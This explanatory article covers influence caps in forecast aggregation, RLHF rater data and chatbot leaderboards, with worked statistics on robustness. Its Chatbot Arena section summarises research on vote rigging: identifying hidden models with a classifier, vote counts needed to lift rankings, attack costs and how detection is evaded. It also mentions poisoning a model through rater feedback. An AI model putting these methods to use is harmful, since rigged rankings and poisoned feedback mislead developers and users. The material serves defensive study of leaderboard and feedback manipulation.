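# Capping individual influence when judgments are combined for AI decisions

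## Contributors, weights and caps

An influence cap is a rule that limits how far any one contributor can move the result when an organisation combines many judgments into one. The contributor may be a forecaster, a trader, a paid rater of chatbot answers, a voter or an AI model. The combined judgments inform decisions about AI, such as whether a government should license large training runs or whether a company should release a new model. They also inform decisions built into AI systems, such as what a chatbot refuses to do or which of two possible replies it gives.

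An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many inputs into one output. Averages, medians, market prices and majority votes are all aggregation rules. Two reasonable rules can give different answers from identical inputs. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 23 voters rank three options, A, B and C. Under the Borda count, which awards two points for a first place and one for a second, C wins. Under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots, A wins. Under ranked pairs, which uses head-to-head majorities, B wins.

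### Where the judgments come from

Policymakers routinely consult experts about AI, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a monthly survey that tries to quantify what those experts believe. It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at prediction, alongside AI scientists and economists. Results are usually reported as medians. For the April and May 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median expert date of 2050, assuming arrival before 2100, for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work).

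A prediction market combines forecasts through trade. A contract pays one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a 30 percent chance, and a trader who thinks the chance is higher can buy and push the price up. A trader's influence therefore grows with the money they bet, which is why one trader's very large bets on the 2024 US presidential election caused so much argument. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes these markets as a multi-billion-dollar industry, with AI systems among the successful traders. AI models also enter forecasting tournaments, and in August 2026 they held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

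The second setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models towards outputs that people prefer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, raters compare or rank possible outputs. If several raters judged the same outputs, the developer combines their verdicts, for example by majority. The developer then trains a reward model, which predicts a score for any output, and finally adjusts the language model (the "policy") to produce outputs with higher scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training, and it deals mostly with style and with preferences that are hard to write down as rules (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

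The usual link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50 percent chance of being preferred. If one scores a point higher, its chance is about 73 percent. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the reward model as a proxy and lists human raters, AI feedback and automatic task checkers as possible sources of labels.

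Many developers fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons at once, without holding anything like a vote. Conitzer and colleagues point out that this is itself an opaque form of aggregation. A rater who supplies 5,000 of 50,000 comparisons supplies a tenth of the evidence, whether or not anyone chose that share. Without a limit on each person's share, one user's feedback could also poison a model.

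In AI-assisted deliberation, members of the public discuss a question or vote on each other's written statements, and software, often a language model, sorts or summarises the results. Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 project, used public input to choose written principles for training a model. A summary has no explicit weights, so a participant who writes at length may shape it more than one who writes a single line. The summary can also be hard to check. Some related systems use rules that are easier to inspect. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, describes the rule behind Community Notes, the system for adding context to posts on X. The rule favours notes that earn good ratings from people on opposing political sides.

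### Weight and influence

Weight is the share an aggregation rule gives to one contributor's input, and influence is how far the output changes when that input changes or is removed. People often use the two words interchangeably.

Suppose five equally weighted forecasters put the chance of an event at 20, 25, 30, 35 and 90 percent. The average is 40 percent. Removing the 35 percent forecast raises the average by 1.25 points, while removing the 90 percent forecast lowers it by 12.5 points, ten times as much, even though both had the same weight. The median of the five forecasts is 30 percent. If the highest forecast rises from 90 to 99 percent, the average rises by 1.8 points and the median doesn't change.

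In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton complained that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness." Karl Pearson quotes him in *Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of a biography of Galton. Galton was thinking of juries assessing damages and committees settling on a grant, where each member ought to have equal authority. So an influence cap can limit weight directly, through a fixed ceiling or a rising price for extra votes, or it can work through the form of the rule that combines the judgments.

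### Why a crowd's average can be accurate

Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. The social scientist Scott Page put this as an exact identity, the diversity prediction theorem:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates.

*How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected* gives the example of a crowd of three whose errors are 12, −14 and 3. The members' squared errors average 116.33. Subtracting the variance of their estimates, 116.22, gives the squared error of the crowd's average, 0.11. The same relation holds for any set of estimates, so the squared error of the average can never exceed the members' average squared error. It can still be large if the members all err in the same direction.

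Galton's famous example comes from a livestock show in the west of England, where 787 people paid sixpence each to guess the dressed weight of an ox. In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) rechecked the original papers, corrected some mistakes and found that the average guess was 1,197 pounds, exactly the true weight. Individual guesses typically missed by about 62 pounds. With independent errors and no common bias, the average of 787 such guesses should miss by around 2 pounds, so luck explains only a little of the average's accuracy.

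### Honest error, shared bias and manipulation

The ox contest suited averaging unusually well. The entrants included butchers and farmers, a prize rewarded good guesses, and Galton thought the sixpenny fee had kept practical jokers away. The remaining errors were mostly honest mistakes that differed from person to person and had no common direction, and the average of such errors tends to shrink as more people contribute.

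When most of a panel is biased in the same direction, capping each member's influence does not remove the bias. If every forecaster's error is a common part plus a private part, averaging reduces the private part but leaves the common part unchanged. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* similarly notes that aggregating the judgments of a large crowd helps a great deal when errors are independent and very little when they are heavily correlated. Forecasts about AI include examples of shared error. In late 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14 percent on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent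 AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all predicted slower progress than occurred over the preceding 18 months. Crowds do not always miss in this way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* records a median forecast of 40 percent on a very hard mathematics test where the result was 40.7 percent.

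Deliberate manipulation differs from both because the contributor chooses the error for its effect. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three raters scoring a chatbot's answer from 0 to 10. Two honestly give it 6 and the third thinks it deserves 3, for an average of 5. If the third rater reports 0 instead, the average drops to 4, closer to the score that rater wanted. The rater need not be malicious, but an attacker who wanted to damage the model could do the same thing. The typical size of an error is a sensible measure for honest mistakes, but for manipulation the relevant number is the most that one person can shift the result.

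### The condition of Golub and Jackson

How much weight can one member keep before a large crowd stops finding the truth? Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, answered this for people who learn by talking to each other. Each person in their model starts with a private estimate of some true value. The estimates are independent of one another and correct on average. Everyone then repeatedly replaces their current estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they listen to. In a connected network, barring some that oscillate for ever, the group settles on a single number:

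consensus = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + sₙpₙ,

where pᵢ is person i's opening estimate and the weights sᵢ add up to one. Because this is a plain weighted sum, weight and influence coincide. The result is that a growing society converges on the truth if and only if the largest of these weights goes to zero.

If every estimate lies between 0 and 1, the variance of the consensus cannot exceed a quarter of the largest weight, so the variance approaches zero as that weight does. If the largest weight stays above some fixed level, the private error of the person holding it remains in the consensus however many others join.

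These final weights can be hard to guess from who listens to whom. In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, the first of three people listens equally to the other two, the second listens only to the first, and the third only to the second. The final weights are two fifths, two fifths and one fifth, so the second person has twice the third's weight even though the first listens to them equally. The condition fails, for example, when a celebrity listens equally to everyone, while everyone else splits their attention evenly between the celebrity and their own opinion. The celebrity keeps about a third of the total weight whether the group has a hundred members or a million.

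In later work, *Degree-Weighted Social Learning* (2023) finds that favouring well-connected people can make a wise society unwise, and that discounting them can make an unwise society wise. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) finds that when few people start with any information, some networks that satisfy the original condition end up repeating one person's signal. The condition also concerns groups that grow without limit, so it gives no cap for a panel of thirty, and it assumes that members have no shared bias.

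### Robustness and information loss

Spreading weight out can reduce accuracy when some people know more than others. For example, ten forecasters might have independent errors and no bias, with one specialist who typically misses by 2 percentage points and nine others who typically miss by 10. An organiser who knew this would get the most accurate average by giving the specialist about 74 percent of the weight.

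| Specialist's weight | Typical error if everyone is honest | Shift if the specialist reports 40 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| 74% (most accurate) | 1.7 points | 29 points |
| 25% (capped) | 2.5 points | 10 points |
| 10% (equal weights) | 3.0 points | 4 points |

Robustness is how little the output worsens when some contributors are mistaken, biased or malicious, and the right-hand column gives one measure of it. Information loss is the accuracy lost when a cap discounts honest, useful input. Here, it is the rise in error from 1.7 to 2.5 or 3.0. Even the milder cap leaves the panel less accurate than the specialist alone. Assessing any cap therefore requires measuring both how much worst-case damage it removes and how much accuracy it loses when everyone is honest.

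The second number is meaningful only if there is a right answer. Forecasts can eventually be checked against one. Whether preference data has one depends on why the developer consulted raters, and Coyne separates three possibilities. Raters may extend the designers' judgments to new cases, provide evidence about a fact or about community standards, or hold some authority as representatives of the public. There is good reason to give experts more weight when raters are providing evidence about a fact. If raters have authority, the question is one of fairness and legitimacy, and a more accurate weighting could still be the wrong one. Voting theorists call a rule anonymous if swapping two people's ballots never changes the result. This requirement rules out unequal weights, and Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether AI training should respect it.

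The main kinds of cap are these:

- A weight ceiling fixes the largest share of an average that one forecaster can have.
- A position limit fixes the largest stake that one trader can hold in a market contract.
- Quadratic voting charges v² credits for v votes on an issue, so the first vote costs 1 credit and the tenth costs 19.
- A per-rater limit restrains people who label a great deal, for instance by averaging within each rater before averaging across raters, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) does in one of its summaries.
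- Medians and related rules bound the pull of an extreme answer, however extreme it is.
- Earned influence starts contributors with little weight and raises it as their record of accuracy grows.
- Equal-voice rules in deliberation give every participant the same say, and may restrict how many delegated votes one person can carry.

Organisers usually apply influence caps to accounts, so someone who opens ten accounts may collect ten allowances. Researchers call this a Sybil attack. Ten real people who agree on their answers beforehand can have much the same effect.

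## Measuring how far one contributor can move the result

A cap discards some honest information, so an organiser should first find out how far each contributor could move the result without one. If nobody can move it far enough to change the decision, a cap has little benefit. The weights alone give a rough estimate. The organiser can get a better one by removing contributors one at a time, working out the worst each could do, and searching for the few inputs the decision depends on.

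### The effective number of contributors

Square each contributor's weight, add up the squares and divide one by the total:

effective number of contributors = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

Ten people with equal weights have an effective number of 10. In the earlier panel of one specialist and nine ordinary forecasters, the most accurate weighting gave the specialist about 74 percent, which makes the effective number 1.8. Capping the specialist at 25 percent raises it to 8. The same calculation works for preference data if each rater's share of the comparisons is used as the weight. If one rater supplies 5,000 of 50,000 comparisons and 45 others supply 1,000 each, the 46 raters have an effective number of about 36.

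When errors are independent and equally large, the variance of a weighted average is one person's variance divided by the effective number. A panel with an effective number of 8 therefore reduces error as much as eight equally weighted people would, however many members it has. The largest weight can never exceed one divided by the square root of the effective number, so when the effective number is 100, nobody holds more than a tenth of the total weight. In Golub and Jackson's celebrity network, the effective number stays near nine whether the group has a hundred members or a million.

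A low figure doesn't prove that a panel needs a cap. The specialist's panel had its lowest effective number under its most accurate weighting.

### Leaving one contributor out

Weights don't show whether anyone's input changed anything. To find out, the organiser recalculates the result without one contributor, notes the change, puts that person back and moves on to the next. For a weighted average there is a formula:

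change when person i leaves = wᵢ × (average − xᵢ) / (1 − wᵢ),

where xᵢ is that person's input. Suppose a government will require a licence if the average of the five forecasts from before (20, 25, 30, 35 and 90 percent) exceeds 35 percent. The average is 40, but without the highest forecast it would be 27.5, so that forecaster alone decides the matter. Nobody else's departure would bring the average below 35.

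Removing any one forecaster moves the median of the same forecasts by at most 2.5 points. That makes the median steadier, though not necessarily more accurate. The forecaster at 90 percent may be the only one who has noticed something, and a leave-one-out test doesn't show whether that forecast reflects insight or error.

### The worst input a contributor could choose

Somebody who wants to manipulate a result won't necessarily give the input they gave last time. Robust statistics, the branch of statistics concerned with bad data, therefore lets one input take any value. If the fifth forecaster reports x, the average is

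(20 + 25 + 30 + 35 + x) / 5 = 22 + x/5.

On a scale from 0 to 100, that forecaster can move the average anywhere from 22 to 42. The median equals the forecaster's estimate if it lies between 25 and 30, and otherwise equals the nearer of those two values.

The influence function generalises this calculation. It measures how much the result changes when a tiny fraction ε of data at the value x is mixed into the rest, divided by ε, as ε shrinks towards zero. For a mean, the influence function is x minus the mean, which grows without limit as x becomes more extreme. For a median, it is plus or minus 1/(2f), however extreme x is, where f is the density of the data at the median.

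However, the density of judgments near the median matters. On a polarised panel, switching from the mean to the median can increase one person's influence. If four members say 5, 10, 90 and 95 percent, a fifth can put the median anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, but the mean only between 40 and 60 percent.

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of inputs that someone must control to push the result arbitrarily far. It makes most sense for quantities with no upper limit, such as a damage estimate in dollars. In a panel of five, one absurd estimate can move the mean arbitrarily far, so the mean's breakdown point is one in five, and it approaches zero as the panel grows. Moving the median that far takes three absurd estimates, so its breakdown point is three in five, and it approaches one half as the panel grows.

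| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Result for 20, 25, 30, 35, 90 | 40 | 30 |
| Change if the 90 is removed | −12.5 | −2.5 |
| Results the fifth forecaster can reach | 22 to 42 | 25 to 30 |
| Bad inputs needed to push it without limit | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Because percentage forecasts must fall between 0 and 100, one of a thousand equally weighted forecasters can move the average by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so a panel of that size hardly needs a further cap against a lone manipulator. Some aggregation rules guarantee that no contributor's effect will exceed a fixed multiple of their weight, a property called Lipschitz resilience.

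### The fewest votes behind a ranking

For a ranking or a yes-or-no decision, the organiser can look for the smallest set of inputs whose removal would change the outcome. With two options and direct votes, the size of that set equals the lead. If one model beats another by 520 votes to 480, removing 40 of its wins erases the lead. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) gives the corresponding counts for fraud. A lead of 40 survives 39 forged votes but only 19 flipped ones, because each flip changes the margin by two.

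Chatbot leaderboards are harder to check. On Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, a visitor enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site then fits Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes together, so a vote between two models can also shift the standing of a third. A file of 57,477 votes contains about 1.65 billion pairs of votes that one could try deleting, and far more sets of three.

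Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, avoid that search with an approximation:

1. They fit the scores to every vote, then take one model inside the top group and one outside it, starting with the closest pair.
2. They estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between the two scores, using the influence function.
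3. They delete the votes that contribute most, up to a set limit.
4. They fit the scores again without those votes, and count a change only if the ranking really does change.

The check takes under three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes. Upsets tend to have the most influence, because a vote's effect depends on the gap between its outcome and the predicted probability. If a model had a 95 percent chance of winning, a loss affects its score 19 times as much as a win.

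The table shows how many deletions changed the leader in each dataset. MT-bench is a set of 80 carefully designed questions, and the two sports datasets are there for comparison.

| Dataset | Judge | Comparisons | Deletions that changed the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Human | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) |
| NBA basketball | None | 109,892 | 17 (0.02%) |
| Chatbot Arena | AI | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) |
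| Vision Arena | Human | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) |
| Webdev Arena | Human | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) |
| Search Arena | Human | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) |
| MT-bench | AI | 2,400 | 40 (1.7%) |
| ATP tennis | None | 278 | 6 (2.2%) |
| MT-bench | Human | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) |

On Chatbot Arena, deleting two human votes swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, the same GPT-4 version had lost to a much weaker model, once on a question about Python packages and once on ideas for C++ projects. Huang, Shen and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, which picked GPT-4's both times.

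This sensitivity is a worst case. Deleting a random 1 percent of the votes, about 575, left the leader unchanged in 77 of 100 trials, and the leader never changed on any other dataset. The narrow gap between the two GPT-4 versions also explains much of the result, since it took 38 deletions to change the leader once the runner-up's matches were excluded. Allowing for statistical uncertainty helps only a little. When models with overlapping confidence intervals could share a place in the ranking, 29 deletions changed the top group.

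Rankings based on AI judges were not clearly less fragile than those based on people. On Chatbot Arena, the human-judged ranking was slightly more fragile for most sizes of top group, though not for the top three. On MT-bench, the AI-judged ranking was more fragile. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that expert raters and better questions made MT-bench rankings steadier than Chatbot Arena's, but MT-bench also compares only six models, which may be further apart in performance.

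All these counts are upper limits, because the approximation can miss a smaller set. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, ran a similar search and needed five deletions or three flipped votes on the same Chatbot Arena data. On Webdev Arena they needed 179 deletions, ten times as many as the earlier search. Differences in method may explain part of the gap, but a ranking that passes one such test could still fail another.

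### From votes to raters

Influence caps apply to raters, and removing a rater differs from deleting single votes because it removes all of that person's votes, including those that cancel out. Huang, Shen and colleagues chose the two votes they deleted, out of 57,477, for their effect on the result, and there is no reason to think that one person cast both. In the 520 to 480 example, a rater who voted 50 times for the leader and 45 times for its rival adds only 5 to the lead. Removing a rater who voted 45 times for the leader and never for the rival would put the rival ahead, 480 to 475.

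A ranking that looks robust when individual votes are deleted can therefore depend on very few people. The human votes on MT-bench came from 58 raters, about 58 votes each, so the 92 deletions that changed its leader amount to less than two raters' typical output. Removing two raters would change the leader only if nearly all their votes were as influential as those 92, which is unlikely, but the vote-level test doesn't rule it out. In the extreme case, a single AI judge supplies every verdict, and the effective number of contributors is one, however many thousand verdicts there are.

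Testing raters directly isn't much harder if the organiser knows who cast which vote. Oyarhoseini and colleagues add up the estimated influence of all the matches involving one AI model to predict what would happen if that model were removed from the leaderboard. An organiser could do the same with all the votes from one rater, then refit the scores without the raters with the largest totals. The test treats each account as a separate rater, so it understates the influence of anyone who uses several accounts (a Sybil attack).

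### Rigging votes on Chatbot Arena

An attacker who wants to add votes for one model on Chatbot Arena must first work out which model wrote which answer, because the site hides the models' names until after the vote. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that a simple classifier based on word counts could recognise most target models with over 95 percent accuracy, given well-chosen prompts. They then simulated adding an attacker's votes to about 1.7 million real ones. The attacker voted for the target whenever it seemed to appear and otherwise abstained.

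Raising the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, and raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. At the bottom of the table, where models had collected fewer votes, 381 votes raised a model from 129th to 125th. Many of the comparisons shown to the attacker did not include the target model, so casting the 3,127 votes required about 206,000 interactions with the site.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to use those other comparisons too. The scores are fitted together, so votes that weaken the target's rivals also help the target. In a simulation with 20,000 added votes, where the attacker knew the models' names, voting on every pair raised targets by about 10 places on average, against about 4 for voting only when the target appeared. One target gained 5 or 6 places without appearing in any added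 comparison. In a more realistic test with 25 models and a classifier that sometimes erred, the average gain was 3 to 5 places. Min and colleagues also report gains from only hundreds of votes, but their main tests use far more.

Both teams experimented on copies of the data, and Chatbot Arena's operators told Huang, Nasr and colleagues that they knew of no real attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. But 3,127 votes is only about 0.2 percent of the total, so without a limit on votes per person, one determined contributor could reorder the top of the leaderboard.

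### What the defences achieved

Huang, Nasr and colleagues express the price of an attack as

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × price of an account + N × price of an action + cost of the classifier,

where N is the number of actions needed, m is the most that one account may perform, and the brackets mean rounding up. With no limit, one account is enough and the attack costs little more than the classifier, about $440. If each account could make 100 interactions, the 206,000 interactions above would require 2,060 accounts. That deters an attacker only if accounts are hard to get, so they recommend login tied to an email address, phone number or social media profile. They suggest setting m from ordinary use, for example at the median. By definition, though, half of honest users do more than the median, so a limit there would throw away some of their votes.

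Another proposal is to reject repeated prompts, which would add about $2.20 to the cost of each action, or roughly $450,000 for 206,000 interactions. A developer promoting its own model could avoid much of this cost by hiding a recognisable mark in the model's answers.

Detecting suspicious voters worked less well. A statistical test caught attackers who voted at random when their target was absent, but missed those who followed the public ranking. Publishing slightly scrambled scores exposed this second group but made the leaderboard less accurate for everyone. Min and colleagues found that an attacker who cast normal votes about 20 percent of the time cut the detection rate to 20 percent and lost less than 15 percent of the gain in rank. They also tried discarding votes that went against a predicted win rate above 70 percent. Attackers who voted on every pair still raised their target 6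 or 7 places, and this kind of filter also removes honest votes for the model predicted to lose.

Chatbot Arena already had rate limits, bot protection and some malicious-user detection before this work, and in January 2025 it was adding login and reCAPTCHA. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), which also recommends verified login, used a public file of about 100,000 votes and found that rigging under 2 percent of them could move many models by two or three places. The number of rigged votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. A limit of 100 votes per account would therefore force an attacker to use about 20 accounts on a leaderboard of that size, and perhaps 1,000 on LMArena's main text leaderboard, which has over 5 million votes. Small specialist leaderboards need tighter limits.

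Khosravi and Huo propose that the platform publish, beside each claim that one model beats another, the number of corrupted votes the claim can withstand. On 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes, claims about clearly separated models withstood about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes, while the claim about the closest of the four pairs they followed withstood about 200. If each account is limited to 50 votes, an attacker would need 41 accounts to overturn a claim that withstands 2,000 forged votes, but only 5 for one that withstands 200.

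### What the measures miss

The effective number of contributors does not account for shared error. If every pair of forecasters has errors with correlation ρ, the variance of their average is one person's variance multiplied by ρ + (1 − ρ)/(effective number). With a correlation of 0.5, a panel with an effective number of 10 is only as accurate as about 1.8 independent forecasters. The measure also depends only on the weights, so it is the same whether the organiser takes the mean or the median.

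Leave-one-out tests can miss the combined influence of people who agree. If five forecasts are 20, 25, 30, 90 and 90 percent, the average is 51. Removing either of the high forecasts leaves the average above 41, so neither forecaster appears to decide whether it clears a threshold of 35. Removing both lowers it to 25. Statisticians call this masking, and it is one reason the vote-deletion searches can miss small sets.

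An aggregation method with a high breakdown point can still allow smaller shifts. If five honest forecasts are 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 percent, and two manipulators replace the lowest two with 100, the median moves from 30 to 40 without breaking down. Worst-case tests also usually assume that contributors choose only their answers, but voters on Chatbot Arena choose the questions too. Fleisig and colleagues raised one model from 33rd place to 18th by adding comparisons in Hungarian, a language in which it did well. Every vote could be sincere, in which case a search for dishonest votes would find nothing. The researchers suggest grouping the prompts and giving each group equal weight.

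The number of inputs needed to flip a decision measures how easily it flips, but not how much the flip matters. Swapping the order of two nearly identical versions of GPT-4 would hardly mislead anyone choosing between them. If one contributor moves a forecast from 60 to 40 percent, the change may matter a great deal, but with a threshold of 35 percent the decision stays the same and the count does not reflect the change.

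## Capping weights when forecasts are averaged

The most direct way to cap influence is to limit each forecaster's weight in the average, for example to a fifth of the total. The argument for a limit is that organisers rarely know exactly how accurate each forecaster is, and that a forecaster may not be honest. If organisers did know, and everyone were honest, a limit could only make the average worse.

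### The best weights and the price of a ceiling

Suppose that forecasters have independent errors and no bias, and that person i's error has variance σᵢ². The variance of the weighted average's error is

w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + … + wₙ²σₙ².

When the weights are at their best, moving a little weight from one person to another does not reduce the error. Extra weight on person i adds error at a rate of 2wᵢσᵢ², so wᵢσᵢ² must be the same for everyone. Each person's best weight is therefore proportional to 1/σᵢ².

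Take ten forecasters whose forecasts run from 0 to 1. One has an error variance of 0.01, a typical miss of 10 percentage points. The other nine have 0.09, a typical miss of 30 points. The best weights give the first forecaster 0.5 and the others about 0.056 each, for a variance of 0.0050. A ceiling of 0.2 moves 0.3 of the weight from the best forecaster to the rest, and the variance rises to

0.2² × 0.01 + 9 × (0.8/9)² × 0.09 = 0.0068.

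Equal weights give 0.0082. In terms of typical misses, the three averages are off by about 7, 8 and 9 points.

Now suppose someone may have bribed the best forecaster or taken over their account, and that their forecast would then be wrong by 1, the largest error the scale allows. The table shows the expected squared error.

| Best forecaster's weight | Honest | Compromised | 1% chance of compromise | 5% chance |
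|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (best if honest) | 0.0050 | 0.2525 | 0.0075 | 0.0174 |
| 0.2 (ceiling) | 0.0068 | 0.0464 | 0.0072 | 0.0088 |
| 0.1 (equal) | 0.0082 | 0.0181 | 0.0083 | 0.0087 |

If q is the chance of compromise, the ceiling is worth using when q × (0.2525 − 0.0464) exceeds (1 − q) × (0.0068 − 0.0050), which happens when q is above about 0.9 percent. This threshold depends heavily on how far off the false report is. If the report is wrong by 0.4 instead of 1, the threshold rises to about 6 percent.

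An organiser who knew q wouldn't need a separate ceiling, because they could include the risk in that forecaster's error variance. The best weight would then be 0.01 / (0.02 + 0.99q), which is about 0.2 when q is 3 percent and 0.1 when q is 8 percent. A ceiling is a rougher tool for organisers who suspect the risk exists but can't estimate its probability.

### Why estimated weights often lose to equal ones

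The example assumed that the error variances were known. Organisers usually have to estimate them from past forecasts, and the results are often disappointing. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) recounts that the economists Stock and Watson coined the term "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004 for the repeated finding that simple combinations beat sophisticated ones. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) adds that the best schemes in Stock and Watson's tests often adapted to the data little or not at all.

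The usual explanation is estimation error, which can be shown with two forecasters. If w* is the best weight on the better forecaster, using w instead adds (w − w*)² × (σ₁² + σ₂²) to the variance. If the best weight is 0.6, equal weights miss it by 0.1. With normally distributed errors, a weight estimated from n resolved questions typically misses by about 0.48/√n, so the organiser needs about 23 resolved questions to match equal weights. If the best weight is 0.9, equal weights miss by 0.4, and a handful of questions is enough. The puzzle therefore arises mainly when forecasters have similar skill.

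Correlated errors make weights harder to estimate. Ten forecasters have 10 variances and 45 correlations to estimate, and thirty have 30 and 435. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* describes how an estimated "optimal" weight can be further from the true optimum than an equal weight, and how weights that suited the past can become unsuitable when conditions change. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, explains that equal weights are optimal when every forecaster has the same error variance and every pair has the same covariance. It also cites work showing that the possible gain over equal weights is often too small to offset the estimation error.

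Data can leave the best weight for a forecast very uncertain. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that searches the news and then forecasts. Its developers looked for the best mix of its forecasts and prediction-market prices, judged by Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and an outcome coded 0 or 1 (lower is better). On one benchmark, the AI's estimated weight was 0.87, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.42 to 1.00. The mix scored 0.079, slightly worse than the AI alone, which scored 0.075.

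Skill may still matter despite these results. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) argues that standard tests of accuracy generally cannot distinguish estimated weights from equal ones, because variability in the underlying forecasts obscures the difference. Some of the ties in this literature may be real gains that nobody had enough data to detect.

### A ceiling as a correction for noisy estimates

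The clearest account of why a ceiling might help comes from finance. Weighting shares to get the least risky portfolio is the same problem as weighting forecasters to get the least variable average. Jagannathan and Ma (2003), in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*, proved that minimising risk with a ceiling on the weights gives the same portfolio as minimising it without a ceiling after altering the table of variances and covariances. The alteration raises the variance of each share held at the ceiling and its covariance with every other share.

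In the example, the ceiling of 0.2 has the same effect as raising the best forecaster's error variance from 0.01 to 0.022 and the covariance between their error and each other forecaster's from zero to 0.006. A simpler way to get the same weights is to keep the errors independent and assume the best forecaster typically misses by 20 points instead of 10.

Statisticians call this kind of adjustment shrinkage, because it pulls an extreme estimate towards the middle. It helps because the forecaster who hits the ceiling is the one whose past errors look smallest, and part of that is usually luck. If ten equally good forecasters have each answered ten questions, the luckiest will more often than not appear to have under half their true error variance. If the forecaster really is as good as their record suggests, the ceiling makes the average less accurate, as in the example.

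Portfolio research supports banning negative weights more strongly than it supports capping large ones. When forecasters' errors are correlated, the best weights can be negative. For example, if one forecaster typically misses by 30 points and another by 10, the first gets a negative weight when the correlation between their errors is above one third. In Jagannathan and Ma's tests, banning negative weights brought most of the benefit, and adding ceilings brought little more.

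Organisers can also shrink the weights towards equality by mixing the estimated weights with equal ones. Going three quarters of the way to equal weights in the example gives the best forecaster 0.2, just as the ceiling does. When forecasters have a range of skills, a ceiling cuts only the largest weights, while shrinkage also narrows the gaps among everyone else. Shrinkage can also fade as evidence builds up. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, fit one set of weights for all their questions and another for each source of forecasts, such as a particular market. The source's own weights count for n/(n + 50), where n is its number of resolved questions, so they count for half after 50. A fixed ceiling stays the same unless the organiser raises it as a forecaster's record grows.

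### Trimming and medians

A weight ceiling limits each person's influence, whatever they forecast. With trimming, the organiser instead drops the highest and lowest forecasts, whoever made them, and averages the rest. The median is the extreme case, where everything except the middle is trimmed. Dropping one forecast from each end of the earlier five (20, 25, 30, 35 and 90 percent) leaves an average of 30 percent. A weight ceiling of one fifth would have no effect on these forecasts, since nobody's weight exceeds it.

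Trimming matters more when forecasts are combined by the geometric mean of their odds than by the ordinary average, because the geometric mean is more sensitive to forecasts near 0 or 100 percent. Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records, trims the extremes before taking the geometric mean of the odds, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Without trimming, if the highest of the five forecasts rises from 90 to 99.9 percent, the combined forecast rises from 41 to 64 percent under the geometric mean, but only from 40 to 42 percent under the ordinary average. Each person still has a weight of one fifth, so a weight ceiling gives little protection under the geometric mean unless the organiser also limits how extreme a forecast may be.

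Evidence on accuracy is mixed. Taylor and Taylor (2020), in *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality*, combined forecasts from 36 teams for the United States and its states. They chose methods that need no track record, because few teams had a complete one. The simple average did well where deaths were high, but the median and some kinds of trimming were more accurate where deaths were low or moderate. In one earlier study they review, trimming beat both the mean and the median on volunteers' estimates. In another, covering 100,000 data series, the best results came from the median and from dropping the innermost bounds of the forecasters' ranges. Dropping those bounds widens the combined range, which helps when forecasters are overconfident.

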